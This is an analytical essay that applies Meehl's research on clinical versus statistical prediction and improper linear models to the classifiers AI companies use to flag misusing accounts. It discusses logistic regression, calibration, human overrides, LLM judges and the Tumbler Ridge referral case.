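# Simple Formulas and Complex Classifiers for Flagging Misuse of AI Systems: Meehl's Clinical-versus-Actuarial Tradition Applied to Account-Level Detection

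## What an account-level misuse classifier does, and the two questions about it

An account-level misuse classifier is a rule that scores an account on an AI service for likely misuse, based on its behaviour over time rather than on single messages. Companies that sell access to large language models use these rules because some customers use the models for fraud, hacking or worse, and no staff could read everything customers write. The rule turns what the company knows about an account into a number, and a high number leads to a closer look and sometimes a ban.

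Psychologists, doctors and parole boards had to make predictions about people from their records long before AI companies did. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgments with simple formulas and found the formulas at least as good in nearly every study. Decades later, other researchers compared simple formulas with machine learning on similar records and often found that the two performed about equally well. Together, these findings suggest that a company could use a very simple rule to find the accounts misusing its system, but whether they support that conclusion depends on what the rule has to do.

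### What companies look for, and why they score the account

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: hacking, fraud, covert influence campaigns, surveillance of people such as dissidents, weapons, dangerous biology, and distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like.

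"Misuse" covers behaviours that have little in common. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scam scripts, impersonate people, translate and keep victims talking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A person planning an attack may do none of these things and send only a handful of worrying messages. Companies therefore tend to run many detectors, each for one kind of harm.

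Some of this misuse is plain in a single message, but much of it is not. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example involving a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site's design, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The single request doesn't show which, but a few thousand such requests from the same account might.

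Planned violence raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. For hacking, the threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its strongest models, includes users who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole. In the weapons cases, Anthropic found that the people involved had split their work over many sessions to hide its purpose.

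Looking at an account's history can also clear it. A request to test a security flaw is much less suspicious when it comes from someone with a record of defensive work. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves attack and defence, and it runs programmes that let security researchers verify their identity and gain wider access.

### From signals to a ban

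The process starts with signals, most of which come from other classifiers that read single messages. Microsoft, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on both the customer's prompts and the model's replies, and labels harmful text and images by category and severity. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in higher-risk settings. Researchers usually call these probes. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads the language model's internal activations while it works. Other signals don't depend on content. One, described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), is an unusual spike in an account's activity compared with typical usage.

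The next step turns many signals into one score. The crudest way is to count, and Sumers and colleagues describe the standard approach as adding up message-level flags into a figure such as a violation rate for each user. They point out that this can miss a click farm, which has a violation rate near zero once a classifier has reduced every interaction to a number. They instead have a language model summarise each interaction, then summarise hundreds of those summaries into a report on the user with a harm rating. This report is a better signal, but how to combine it with the others remains an open question.

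Microsoft's scoring takes into account how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional and the direction of the trend. Repeated attempts to get past the model's refusals, for example, raise the score. Microsoft also offers its business customers a tool for finding abusers among their own users, and describes that tool's method more explicitly. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes each user's score as "a weighted combination" of the results from all harm categories and all detectors, which include small machine learning models and prompted language models. Qiyang does not give the weights or explain how Microsoft chose them.

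Anthropic has published a similarly built score for a different purpose. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) rated 832 accounts that the company had already banned for malicious hacking. Each account could receive up to 35 points for the threat the person posed, 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and 30 for actual or possible impact. Removing technical skill, which was one ingredient of the first part, barely changed the ranking of the accounts (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). Some of that agreement is expected, since the two versions share most of their ingredients. The score also ranks known offenders against one another, which should be easier than finding them among millions of innocent users.

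Flagging users by score requires a cut-off. Qiyang mentions two ways to set it, which are to flag every user above a threshold or to flag the top N users whatever their scores. With a threshold, the number of cases to review rises and falls with the amount of suspicious activity. A top-N rule keeps the workload fixed, but in a quiet week the last few users on the list may have done very little.

Companies respond to flagged use in steps of increasing severity. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold for biological, chemical or cyber harm to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off particular capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Microsoft normally has a language model check the flagged material first and brings in an employee when the automated review's confidence is too low.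 It then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists the steps for its Gemini models as an email, temporary limits, suspension and, "as a last resort", closure. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists warnings, suspensions and terminations, and banned users can appeal.

Extra monitoring on a weak suspicion may do an innocent person little harm, but a ban can stop their work. So it makes sense to set several thresholds on the same score, with the highest for the harshest response.

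### Logistic regression and a toy account

The simplest rule in wide use for turning signals into a probability is logistic regression. It adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a feature of the account, here 1 if a signal is present and 0 if absent. Each b is a weight. The intercept, b₀, sets the score of an account with no signals. The second line converts the sum z, which can be any number, into a probability p. An analyst finds the weights by taking past accounts whose status the company knows and choosing the values that make those outcomes most probable.

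Suppose the intercept is −6 and there are three signals. Repeated attempts to get around refusals add 2, harmful-content flags on several different days add 1.5, and a sudden spike in activity adds 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Signals present | Sum z | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.25% |
| Activity spike | −5 | 0.67% |
| Flags on several days | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| Repeated attempts to get around refusals | −4 | 1.8% |
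| Repeated attempts and flags | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| All three | −1.5 | 18% |

The weights are easier to read as odds. A signal with weight b multiplies the odds of misuse by e^b, so the three signals multiply them by about 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, and all three together multiply them by 90. The account started at odds of about 1 to 403, so with all three signals its odds are about 1 to 4.5, and it is still more likely innocent than not.

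In a logistic regression, a spike in activity multiplies the odds of misuse by 2.7 whatever else is true of the account. But a spike might mean almost nothing for a start-up that has just launched an app, and a great deal for someone who has spent the week trying to break the model's refusals. Statisticians call it an interaction when the meaning of one feature depends on another. An analyst who suspects a particular interaction can add it by hand, as an extra column that equals 1 only when both signals are present.

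A complex classifier can learn interactions between features without anyone specifying them. It can also learn nonlinear effects, such as a tenth flagged message mattering less than the second. Boosted trees do this with hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, applying a nonlinear function after each layer. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table when given its labelled rows. Because these models are so flexible, they can fit chance patterns in the data, and no short list of weights explains their predictions.

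All of these methods work on tabular data, with one row per case and one column per feature. For an AI service, it isn't obvious what a row should represent. Microsoft's own abuse monitoring works at the level of a business customer's Azure resource, as Qiyang notes, and one resource can serve thousands of people. Microsoft's tool for customers works at the level of individual users, but only if the customer sends an identifier with each request. OpenAI offers its business customers a similar identifier so that it can act against one person without shutting down a whole application.

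### How to tell whether a classifier is good

Take 10,000 accounts, of which 50 misuse the service. A classifier flags 140 accounts, and 40 of those really are misusing it.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of those positive cases that the classifier flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 100 out of 9,950, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 40 out of 140, or 29%. People often confuse the last two. This classifier flags only about one innocent user in a hundred, yet 100 of the 140 users it flags are innocent.

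All of these figures except the base rate change when the company moves the threshold. AUC ("area under the curve") also stays the same, so researchers like to use it to compare formulas. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability in the toy table would leave the AUC unchanged but make the probabilities wrong. The classifier would lose its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives each of a thousand accounts an 18% probability of misuse, about 180 of them turn out to be misusing the service. A top-N rule doesn't require calibration because it uses only the order of the scores, but a company that wants to ban accounts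 only above, say, a 95% probability of misuse does need it.

Microsoft shows its customers an abuse score from 0 to 1. A higher score means a higher risk, but Microsoft does not present a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of abuse. It advises customers to check other signals before throttling or suspending a flagged user.

### Two questions that people run together

Meehl asked whether a person or a formula should combine the evidence about a case. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head. In mechanical prediction, which Meehl also called actuarial, a fixed and fully specified rule combines it, so the same inputs always give the same output. An AI company faces this question when an employee reviews a high-scoring account and may overrule the score.

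The other question is whether the formula should be simple or complex. Both kinds are mechanical rules, because neither a sum of three signals nor a neural network with fixed weights relies on anyone's intuition. This question comes up earlier, when engineers choose how to compute the score. It became practical only once computers could fit complex classifiers, and its evidence comes from different studies, mostly comparisons of AUC on the same table of data.

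An answer to one question does not settle the other. In Meehl's comparisons, formulas outperformed human experts. His work is sometimes cited as a reason to prefer simple formulas to machine learning, but if formulas in general beat experts, that favours boosted trees as much as logistic regression. A tie between boosted trees and logistic regression on hospital records is also no evidence about whether a trained investigator, reading the actual conversations, would do better than both.

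The language models that now review flagged accounts fit awkwardly into this scheme. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read material and decide whether it shows misuse. It reads the raw conversation much as a person would, but with a frozen model, a fixed prompt and no randomness, it can also give the same output every time, as a formula does. Unlike with a formula, nobody has written down how it weighs the evidence, and a new prompt or model version can unintentionally change the weighing. Meehl's comparisons of experts and formulas included nothing like an LLM judge, so the old results apply to LLM judges only by analogy.

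## Human judgment versus a formula

In 1954, Meehl asked whether an expert or a fixed rule predicts a person's behavior more accurately when both use the same file on that person. His question started broader arguments.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates two rules for fairly comparing human judgment with a formula. First, both must use exactly the same data, so that only the way of combining the data differs. Second, overfitting, which means matching chance patterns in the cases used to build the formula, must not inflate the formula's measured accuracy. Researchers avoid this by testing the formula on new cases, using a very large sample, or choosing the weights without looking at the outcomes.

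People who use both human judgment and a formula must still choose between them when the two disagree. Grove and Meehl (1996) make this point in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, replying to the many practitioners who say there is nothing to argue about because they use both. Their example is an applicant to dental school. If an equation predicts success and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Such disagreements are common in most fields.

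### Collecting facts and combining them

A formula can use subjective judgments as inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of the items were clinicians' own judgments, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman set the weights by hand, based on earlier research. The scale was right about 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff, and about 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 49% for the staff. The staff also helped judge the treatment's outcomes, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate.

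An even cleaner example is Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, which Dawes and colleagues summarise. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. So the pathologists had seen useful information on the slides but lost it when they combined the features in their heads.

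These studies suggest that people should make the observations and a formula should combine them. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) also read the earlier reviews as showing that people collect information well but combine it less well. An employee who reads an account's conversations could therefore record a few observations, such as whether the user has named a real target, and a logistic regression could weigh them.

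The line between supplying evidence and combining it is not always clear. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall impression of a case should count as one more input to the formula or as a judgment that has already combined the evidence. They give no firm answer, because almost every input involves some human interpretation. A reviewer's note that a conversation "feels like planning" could count as either.

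### What the comparisons found

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess used the records of 3,000 paroled prisoners in Illinois to count how many of 21 factors were favourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. About 20 such studies existed when Meehl wrote his 1954 book.

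Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the 136 studies they could find by the 1990s that compared human predictions with mechanical ones. According to Grove and Meehl, each study had to be in English, concern health or human behaviour, and report the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one mechanical prediction. The reviewers excluded studies in which the two sides judged different people, studies in which each side had information the other lacked, and some in which the experts could decline to judge hard cases. In most of the remaining studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula use more information than the experts had. A lack of information therefore cannot explain any cases in which the experts were less accurate.

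On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and colleagues found the formulas substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts substantially better in 6% to 16%. A substantial difference here is roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. In the version of the analysis that Grove and Meehl report, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were close to a tie and 8 favoured the expert. Those 8 had nothing obvious in common, though the reviewers had hoped to find areas where experts do better. The experts' training and experience made little difference.

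The most common result other than a win for the formula was a tie. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because a formula is usually cheaper to run. That is reasonable for an AI service with millions of accounts, but a tie doesn't show that the formula is more accurate.

In a later review of a narrower field, Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods 13% more accurate. For predictions of violent or criminal behaviour, the advantage was 17%, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. These predictions are the closest in the older literature to misuse detection, though the people studied were mostly offenders and patients whom clinicians could examine in person.

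Kuncel and colleagues analyzed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They compared how strongly human judgments and formula-based predictions correlated with later outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
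| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap is wide for job performance and almost zero in the last row, where the figure for human judgment comes from only 161 students. When Kuncel and colleagues applied the strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes, but the experts never did better than the formula. The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used.

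Medicine has some exceptions. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care patients, predicted less well than a specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories. The specialist probably noticed things that the scoring system did not record. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors' judgment at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. Few studies have compared doctors with published rules for diagnosing particular illnesses, and the rules have rarely done better. Much of the difference in those studies seems to come from different thresholds for calling a patient sick, so it may have little to do with how the doctors or the rules combine the evidence.

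Much of the evidence is also old and flawed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined reviews that had found structured methods of judging risk to be better than unstructured ones. Two thirds of the studies in those reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious methodological flaws. Many used a stand-in for human judgment, such as a legal or administrative decision, which may have had aims other than prediction. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* later made more careful, direct comparisons, covering 31 studies and 45,673 judgments about violent, sexual or any offending. The tools again predicted better, and allowing for the quality of the studies did not change this.

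### Why people lose

Formulas outperform experts partly because experts are inconsistent. An expert who gives great weight to a previous conviction on Monday may give it less on Thursday, in a case with the same facts. Kuncel and colleagues describe a way to measure this inconsistency, which psychologists call the lens model. The researcher fits a formula to many of one expert's past judgments to estimate how the expert weighs each fact on average, then compares how well the expert and the formula predict the actual outcomes. The formula usually predicts better, although it is derived entirely from the expert's judgments. Its only advantage is that it applies the expert's weights the same way every time.

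Inconsistency would be harmless if the expert departed from the usual weights for good reasons. Researchers test this by checking whether the part of the judgments that the fitted formula cannot explain helps predict the outcome. It generally predicts little or nothing. Dawes and colleagues also conclude from earlier work of this kind that a weighted sum could have reproduced whatever part of an expert's judgment tracks the outcome.

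The other source of error is how experts weight the facts. They can give too much weight to a striking fact and too little to a dull one. Dawes and colleagues open with a study of parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where an interviewer rated each prisoner and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. None of the ratings predicted whether the board would later consider the parolee a failure, and the strongest correlation was 0.06. Three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions and number of prison rule violations) together reached 0.22. Both correlations are weak. Much of what decides whether someone reoffends, such as which old friends they run into in the first week, happens after the prediction, so no method could have used it.

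The evidence in Meehl's tradition is less clear on whether a formula should include interactions between variables. In the 136 studies, formulas with interactions beat the experts by a larger margin than formulas without them, but one very large study of psychiatric diagnosis accounted for nearly all of this difference. When Grove and Meehl excluded that study, the difference was about two percentage points in the share of correct predictions.

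### The broken leg

Clinicians' best objection to formulas came from Meehl. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep the 84% estimate. The equation omits broken legs because they are too rare to matter on average, but in this case the broken leg decides the outcome. Each such fact is rare, but there may be so many different ones that together they affect a sizeable share of cases.

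Grove and Meehl accept all of this and answer with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, agree on 800, and are both right in 600 of those. In the other 200, the expert overrules the formula, so exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 120, the expert finishes with 720 correct predictions and the formula with 680. An expert who is right more often than not when overruling the formula must therefore do better overall. The comparisons show that experts almost never do better overall, so when they overrule the formula, they are usually wrong at least as often as they are right. They treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions.

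A real broken leg differs from most supposed ones because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how a cast affects a person's movements. A parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have found a new sense of purpose can't be sure that the change is real or how it would affect the prisoner's behavior.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this reply. The arithmetic covers every disagreement between expert and formula, and many disagreements have nothing to do with a special fact. The expert may have weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. True broken-leg cases could be a small group in which the expert is usually right, hidden in a larger group of errors. If so, telling experts never to overrule the formula would prevent the correct exceptions too. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts should overrule it only when the evidence is very clear,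 but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

Accounts on an AI service can also have the equivalent of a broken leg. A reviewer may discover that an account full of requests about security flaws belongs to a company testing its own systems, and that fact should outweigh a high score. But the reviewer has to know that it is true, and a user's claim to be a tester is much weaker evidence than a hip cast because anyone can type it. Programmes that verify the identity of security researchers, such as OpenAI's, bring the reviewer closer to the certainty needed to overrule the score.

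### What happens when people may overrule the score

Probation services have since produced something close to the missing test. Many of them score offenders with a formula, let officers change the result, and record the changes. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people on federal supervision in the United States. The formula uses 15 predictors to sort people into four risk levels. Officers who disagree can move someone to another level with a supervisor's approval.

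Officers overrode the formula for 10.6% of these people, nearly always to raise their risk level. The adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones. Police rearrested 15% of those with an override within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole group. That comparison is slightly unfair to the officers, since many of the people they moved up had started in the lowest category. An earlier study of 58,524 assessments by Cohen and two other colleagues, which the 2020 paper reviews, compared people with an override to others at the same original level. The two groups reoffended at about the same rate, so the officers' extra knowledge did not detectably improve the predictions.

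In most other studies, predictions also got worse when officers overrode the formula. In Canada, officers overrode it for 35.1% of people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of others, and predictions got worse. Among young Canadian offenders, every override raised the risk level, and predictions again got worse. In Ohio, a tool's predictions for young offenders got slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that the predictions of a tool used in Ontario were generally worse after overrides.

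The federal figures may misrepresent how well officers judge risk, though. Nearly half of the overrides followed a policy that tells officers to treat people convicted of sex offences as a special case. An officer who moves such a person up may think that a new arrest is unlikely, but that the crime would be so serious that even a small chance justifies closer supervision. Cohen and colleagues measure success by arrests for any felony or misdemeanour, so such a decision looks like a bad forecast even if the officer was not predicting an arrest. Closer supervision might also have prevented some arrests, or uncovered offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

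Laboratory studies avoid these complications and support the same conclusion. Dawes and colleagues describe one in which people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them that a simple rule, picking the player whose team finished higher, was right 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. By 1993, researchers had tried the experiment in only a few settings, including this one.

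Structured professional judgment, as forensic psychologists call it, is a compromise between free judgment and a formula. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* explains that it guides the evaluator through a set of fixed and changeable risk factors but produces no automatic score, so the evaluator decides the final level of risk. By Meehl's definition this is still clinical prediction, because a person combines the factors. Yet in 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison with actuarial tools, neither approach was clearly better.

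That result suggests that the arithmetic is not all that matters. A fixed list makes every evaluator look at the same facts and keeps out facts with no known link to violence. Even without a formula, this may remove much of the inconsistency that makes unaided experts less accurate. It would explain why structured judgment does about as well as a score while overrides reduce accuracy, since an officer who overrides a score usually does so for a reason outside the list.

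### Is an LLM judge a clinician or a formula?

An LLM judge that reads an account's whole history is automated, yet it weighs the case as a whole. Grove and Meehl write that every actuarial procedure is mechanical, but some mechanical procedures are not actuarial. For example, a computer that prints interpretations of a personality test is mechanical because it gives the same text for the same answers. Its interpretations are not necessarily statistical predictions, because they may never have been checked against what happened to the patients.

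An LLM judge set up to give repeatable answers is mechanical in this sense. It becomes actuarial only if the company checks its ratings against accounts whose true status is known and uses the results to decide what each rating means. Without that check, the company doesn't know how often a "high risk" rating is correct, even if the judge gives it consistently.

The lens model studies show that an expert's own weights, applied consistently, predict better than the expert does. An LLM judge gets part of this benefit because fatigue doesn't affect it. But it may rate two accounts differently because their owners worded the same requests differently, an inconsistency that a formula with three yes-or-no signals cannot have. The weights it gives to the evidence may also be wrong, and then it makes the same mistake on every account, whereas twenty human reviewers make different mistakes, some of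 which cancel out in the totals.

The older studies suggest a better use for LLM judges, in the role Einhorn gave his pathologists. The model would answer a fixed list of questions about the account, such as whether the user returned to the same harmful goal on several days, and a logistic regression would combine the answers. A company could ask the model for an overall rating as well and test whether the rating or the regression predicts better on accounts that were not used to fit the regression. It could also add the overall rating to the regression as another input. The harm rating that Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic get from their summaries of a user's activity could serve as that input, although such a rating already combines some of the evidence.

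Formulas outperformed psychiatrists on files that could be reduced to a few dozen facts, which doesn't mean the formula will outperform the LLM judge here. If the evidence of misuse lies in the overall meaning of a long conversation, a list of questions written in advance may miss it, and the LLM judge would then do better because it has more information. Dawes and colleagues would not count that as evidence for holistic judgment, since the two methods used different data. But the company only wants to find the right accounts, so it should use the better method anyway.

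### OpenAI's review procedure and the Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI combines several of these methods to look for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag an account, then trained people review the flagged material in context and use structured criteria to help decide what to do, including whether to tell the police. In the terms of this literature, this is a mechanical screen followed by something like structured professional judgment.

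The research gives some support to this order. A person reading the conversation has information that the flag leaves out, much as the intensive care specialist had information that APACHE-II lacked. The criteria should also help reviewers agree more often. The danger is that reviewers will set the criteria aside on a hunch. In probation, such exceptions went almost entirely in one direction. At an AI company, they could go either way, depending on whether reviewers are more afraid of missing an attack or of reporting an innocent customer.

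In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account, and the company banned it but did not refer the user to the police. In February 2026 the user carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then changed its criteria for contacting the police, and it has since faced lawsuits over the case.

The case does not show that human review failed and a formula would have done better, or that a machine's flag should never have been left to a fixed set of criteria. We know about this account because of what its owner did later. To judge the method, we would need to know how many other accounts looked the same to the reviewers in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and how a rival method would have classified all of them. A formula that would have referred this user might also have referred thousands of others.

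One attack also does not refute a low estimate. If reviewers think that each of 500 people has a 1 in 500 chance of carrying out an attack, and one of them does, the number of attacks matches the reviewers' estimates. A single case can show that a prediction was wrong only if the prediction was close to certain.

There is a further question that accuracy cannot settle, which is how likely an attack has to be before the company calls the police. Let p be the probability that the user will attack someone. Let B be the harm that a justified referral can be expected to prevent, and C the harm that a referral does to a person who would never have attacked anyone. Referring the user does more good than harm when

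p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

To use invented numbers, if B is 199 times as large as C, the company should refer anyone whose probability is above 0.5% to the police. If B is 999 times as large, the threshold falls to 0.1%. If the reviewers put a user's probability at 0.3%, they would do nothing under the higher threshold and refer the user to the police under the lower one, even though their estimate is the same.

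OpenAI's reviewers may have underestimated the danger in June 2025, in which case better evidence or a better way of combining it would have helped. Or they may have estimated it correctly but applied too high a threshold for referral, in which case no classifier, simple or complex, would have changed the outcome. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, which shows only that the two actions had different thresholds. That difference is sensible, since a police visit can do an innocent person more harm than losing access to a chatbot. By changing its referral criteria, OpenAI acted as though they were at least part of the problem. With a lower threshold, it will also refer more innocent people to the police, and when attacks are very rare, most of the people referred will be innocent.

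The lawsuits may push the referral threshold lower than the arithmetic would. Victims of a missed attack can sue, and people remember the attack, while the harm of needless referrals is spread over many people, few of whom will make the news. Probation officers face a similar imbalance, which may be one reason nearly all of their overrides raise the risk level.

### Meta's comparison of AI with its reviewers

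Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, claimed in 2026 that its AI review makes fewer errors than its human staff. Meehl asked a similar question, and Meta's claim is consistent with the older studies. But users have complained that the company wrongly banned them.

An AI system can be more accurate than human reviewers and still give more people good reason to complain. Suppose human reviewers decide 100,000 cases and wrongly ban 2% of the accounts, or 2,000. An AI system with half that error rate that decides 500,000 cases will wrongly ban 5,000. Complaints also reveal only one kind of error, because users who broke the rules and weren't banned don't report the mistake.

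The claim would count as evidence in Meehl's sense only if the AI and the staff judged the same cases from the same material, and someone determined the right answers independently of both. If the company treats a senior reviewer's opinion as the right answer, the comparison measures agreement with senior reviewers. That may be a fair standard for whether a photograph breaks a rule on nudity, since the decision depends only on the rule and the picture. It is a weaker standard for whether an account's owner intends to defraud someone, since the senior reviewer also has to guess.

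## Why simple formulas come close to the best ones

When a formula built from an expert's judgments predicts better than the expert, the reason may be partly the expert's weights, or only that the formula applies its weights consistently. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test in which Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, replaced the weights with random numbers and found that the formulas predicted about as well as before.

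### Formulas whose weights nobody fitted

Dawes calls a weighted sum a proper linear model when its weights fit the outcome as closely as possible, as in ordinary regression. In an improper linear model, the analyst chooses the weights some other way, such as setting them all equal, using intuition, deriving them from an expert's judgments or drawing them at random.

Dawes and Corrigan randomized only the size of each weight. They first chose whether each feature would raise or lower the prediction, so that a higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They built 10,000 such formulas for each data set and averaged their accuracy. The table gives correlations between the predictions and the actual outcome.

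| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the human judges in every row, and better than the fitted weights in every row but the first. The two middle rows cover the same 90 students, so equal weights did better than fitted weights in two of the three data sets. The figure of 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 students.

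The number of cases per feature explains much of the pattern. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 features, or 78 patients per feature, and fitted weights easily outperformed equal weights. The grades data had nine students per feature. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per feature before they do better than equal weights on new cases.

Dawes's best-known example predicts marital happiness from only two features, by subtracting a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. In a colleague's data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and only 2 of the 30 happy ones did. In a second sample, of 27 people, the difference correlated at 0.40 with happiness, while neither rate was a significant predictor alone. A Texas study found a correlation of 0.81, but its subjects rated their marriages after counting, and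 one decided to divorce on seeing the totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking about happiness before the counting starts.

Equal weights can also be useful when there is no outcome to fit the weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and both sides of the public argument brought in ballistics experts. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had the experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. But Dawes notes that any weights would have led to one of only eight bullets, because each of the others lost to some other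 bullet on the ratings. Most of the benefit came from separating the questions and getting good ratings.

### The flat maximum

Different weights often give nearly the same scores, and a short calculation shows why. Standardise each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all features vary by the same amount. Let R be the table of correlations between the features, and let a and b be two lists of weights. The variance of the first weighted sum is a′Ra, which adds up aᵢ × aⱼ × rᵢⱼ over every pair of features, counting each feature's pairing with itself. The covariance of the two sums is a′Rb. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation between the two scores:

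r = a′Rb / √(a′Ra × b′Rb)

Suppose we have three features, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and compare weights of (1, 2, 3) with equal weights of (1, 1, 1).

- a′Ra = (1 + 4 + 9) + 0.5 × 2 × (2 + 3 + 6) = 25
- b′Rb = 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6
- a′Rb = (1 + 2 + 3) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 12

The correlation is 12 / √150, or 0.98. One formula gives the third feature three times the weight of the first and the other treats them alike, yet they put cases in almost the same order. Here is the same calculation for some other weights, each compared with (1, 1, 1):

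| Weights | Features correlate at 0.5 | Features uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.58 | 0.33 |

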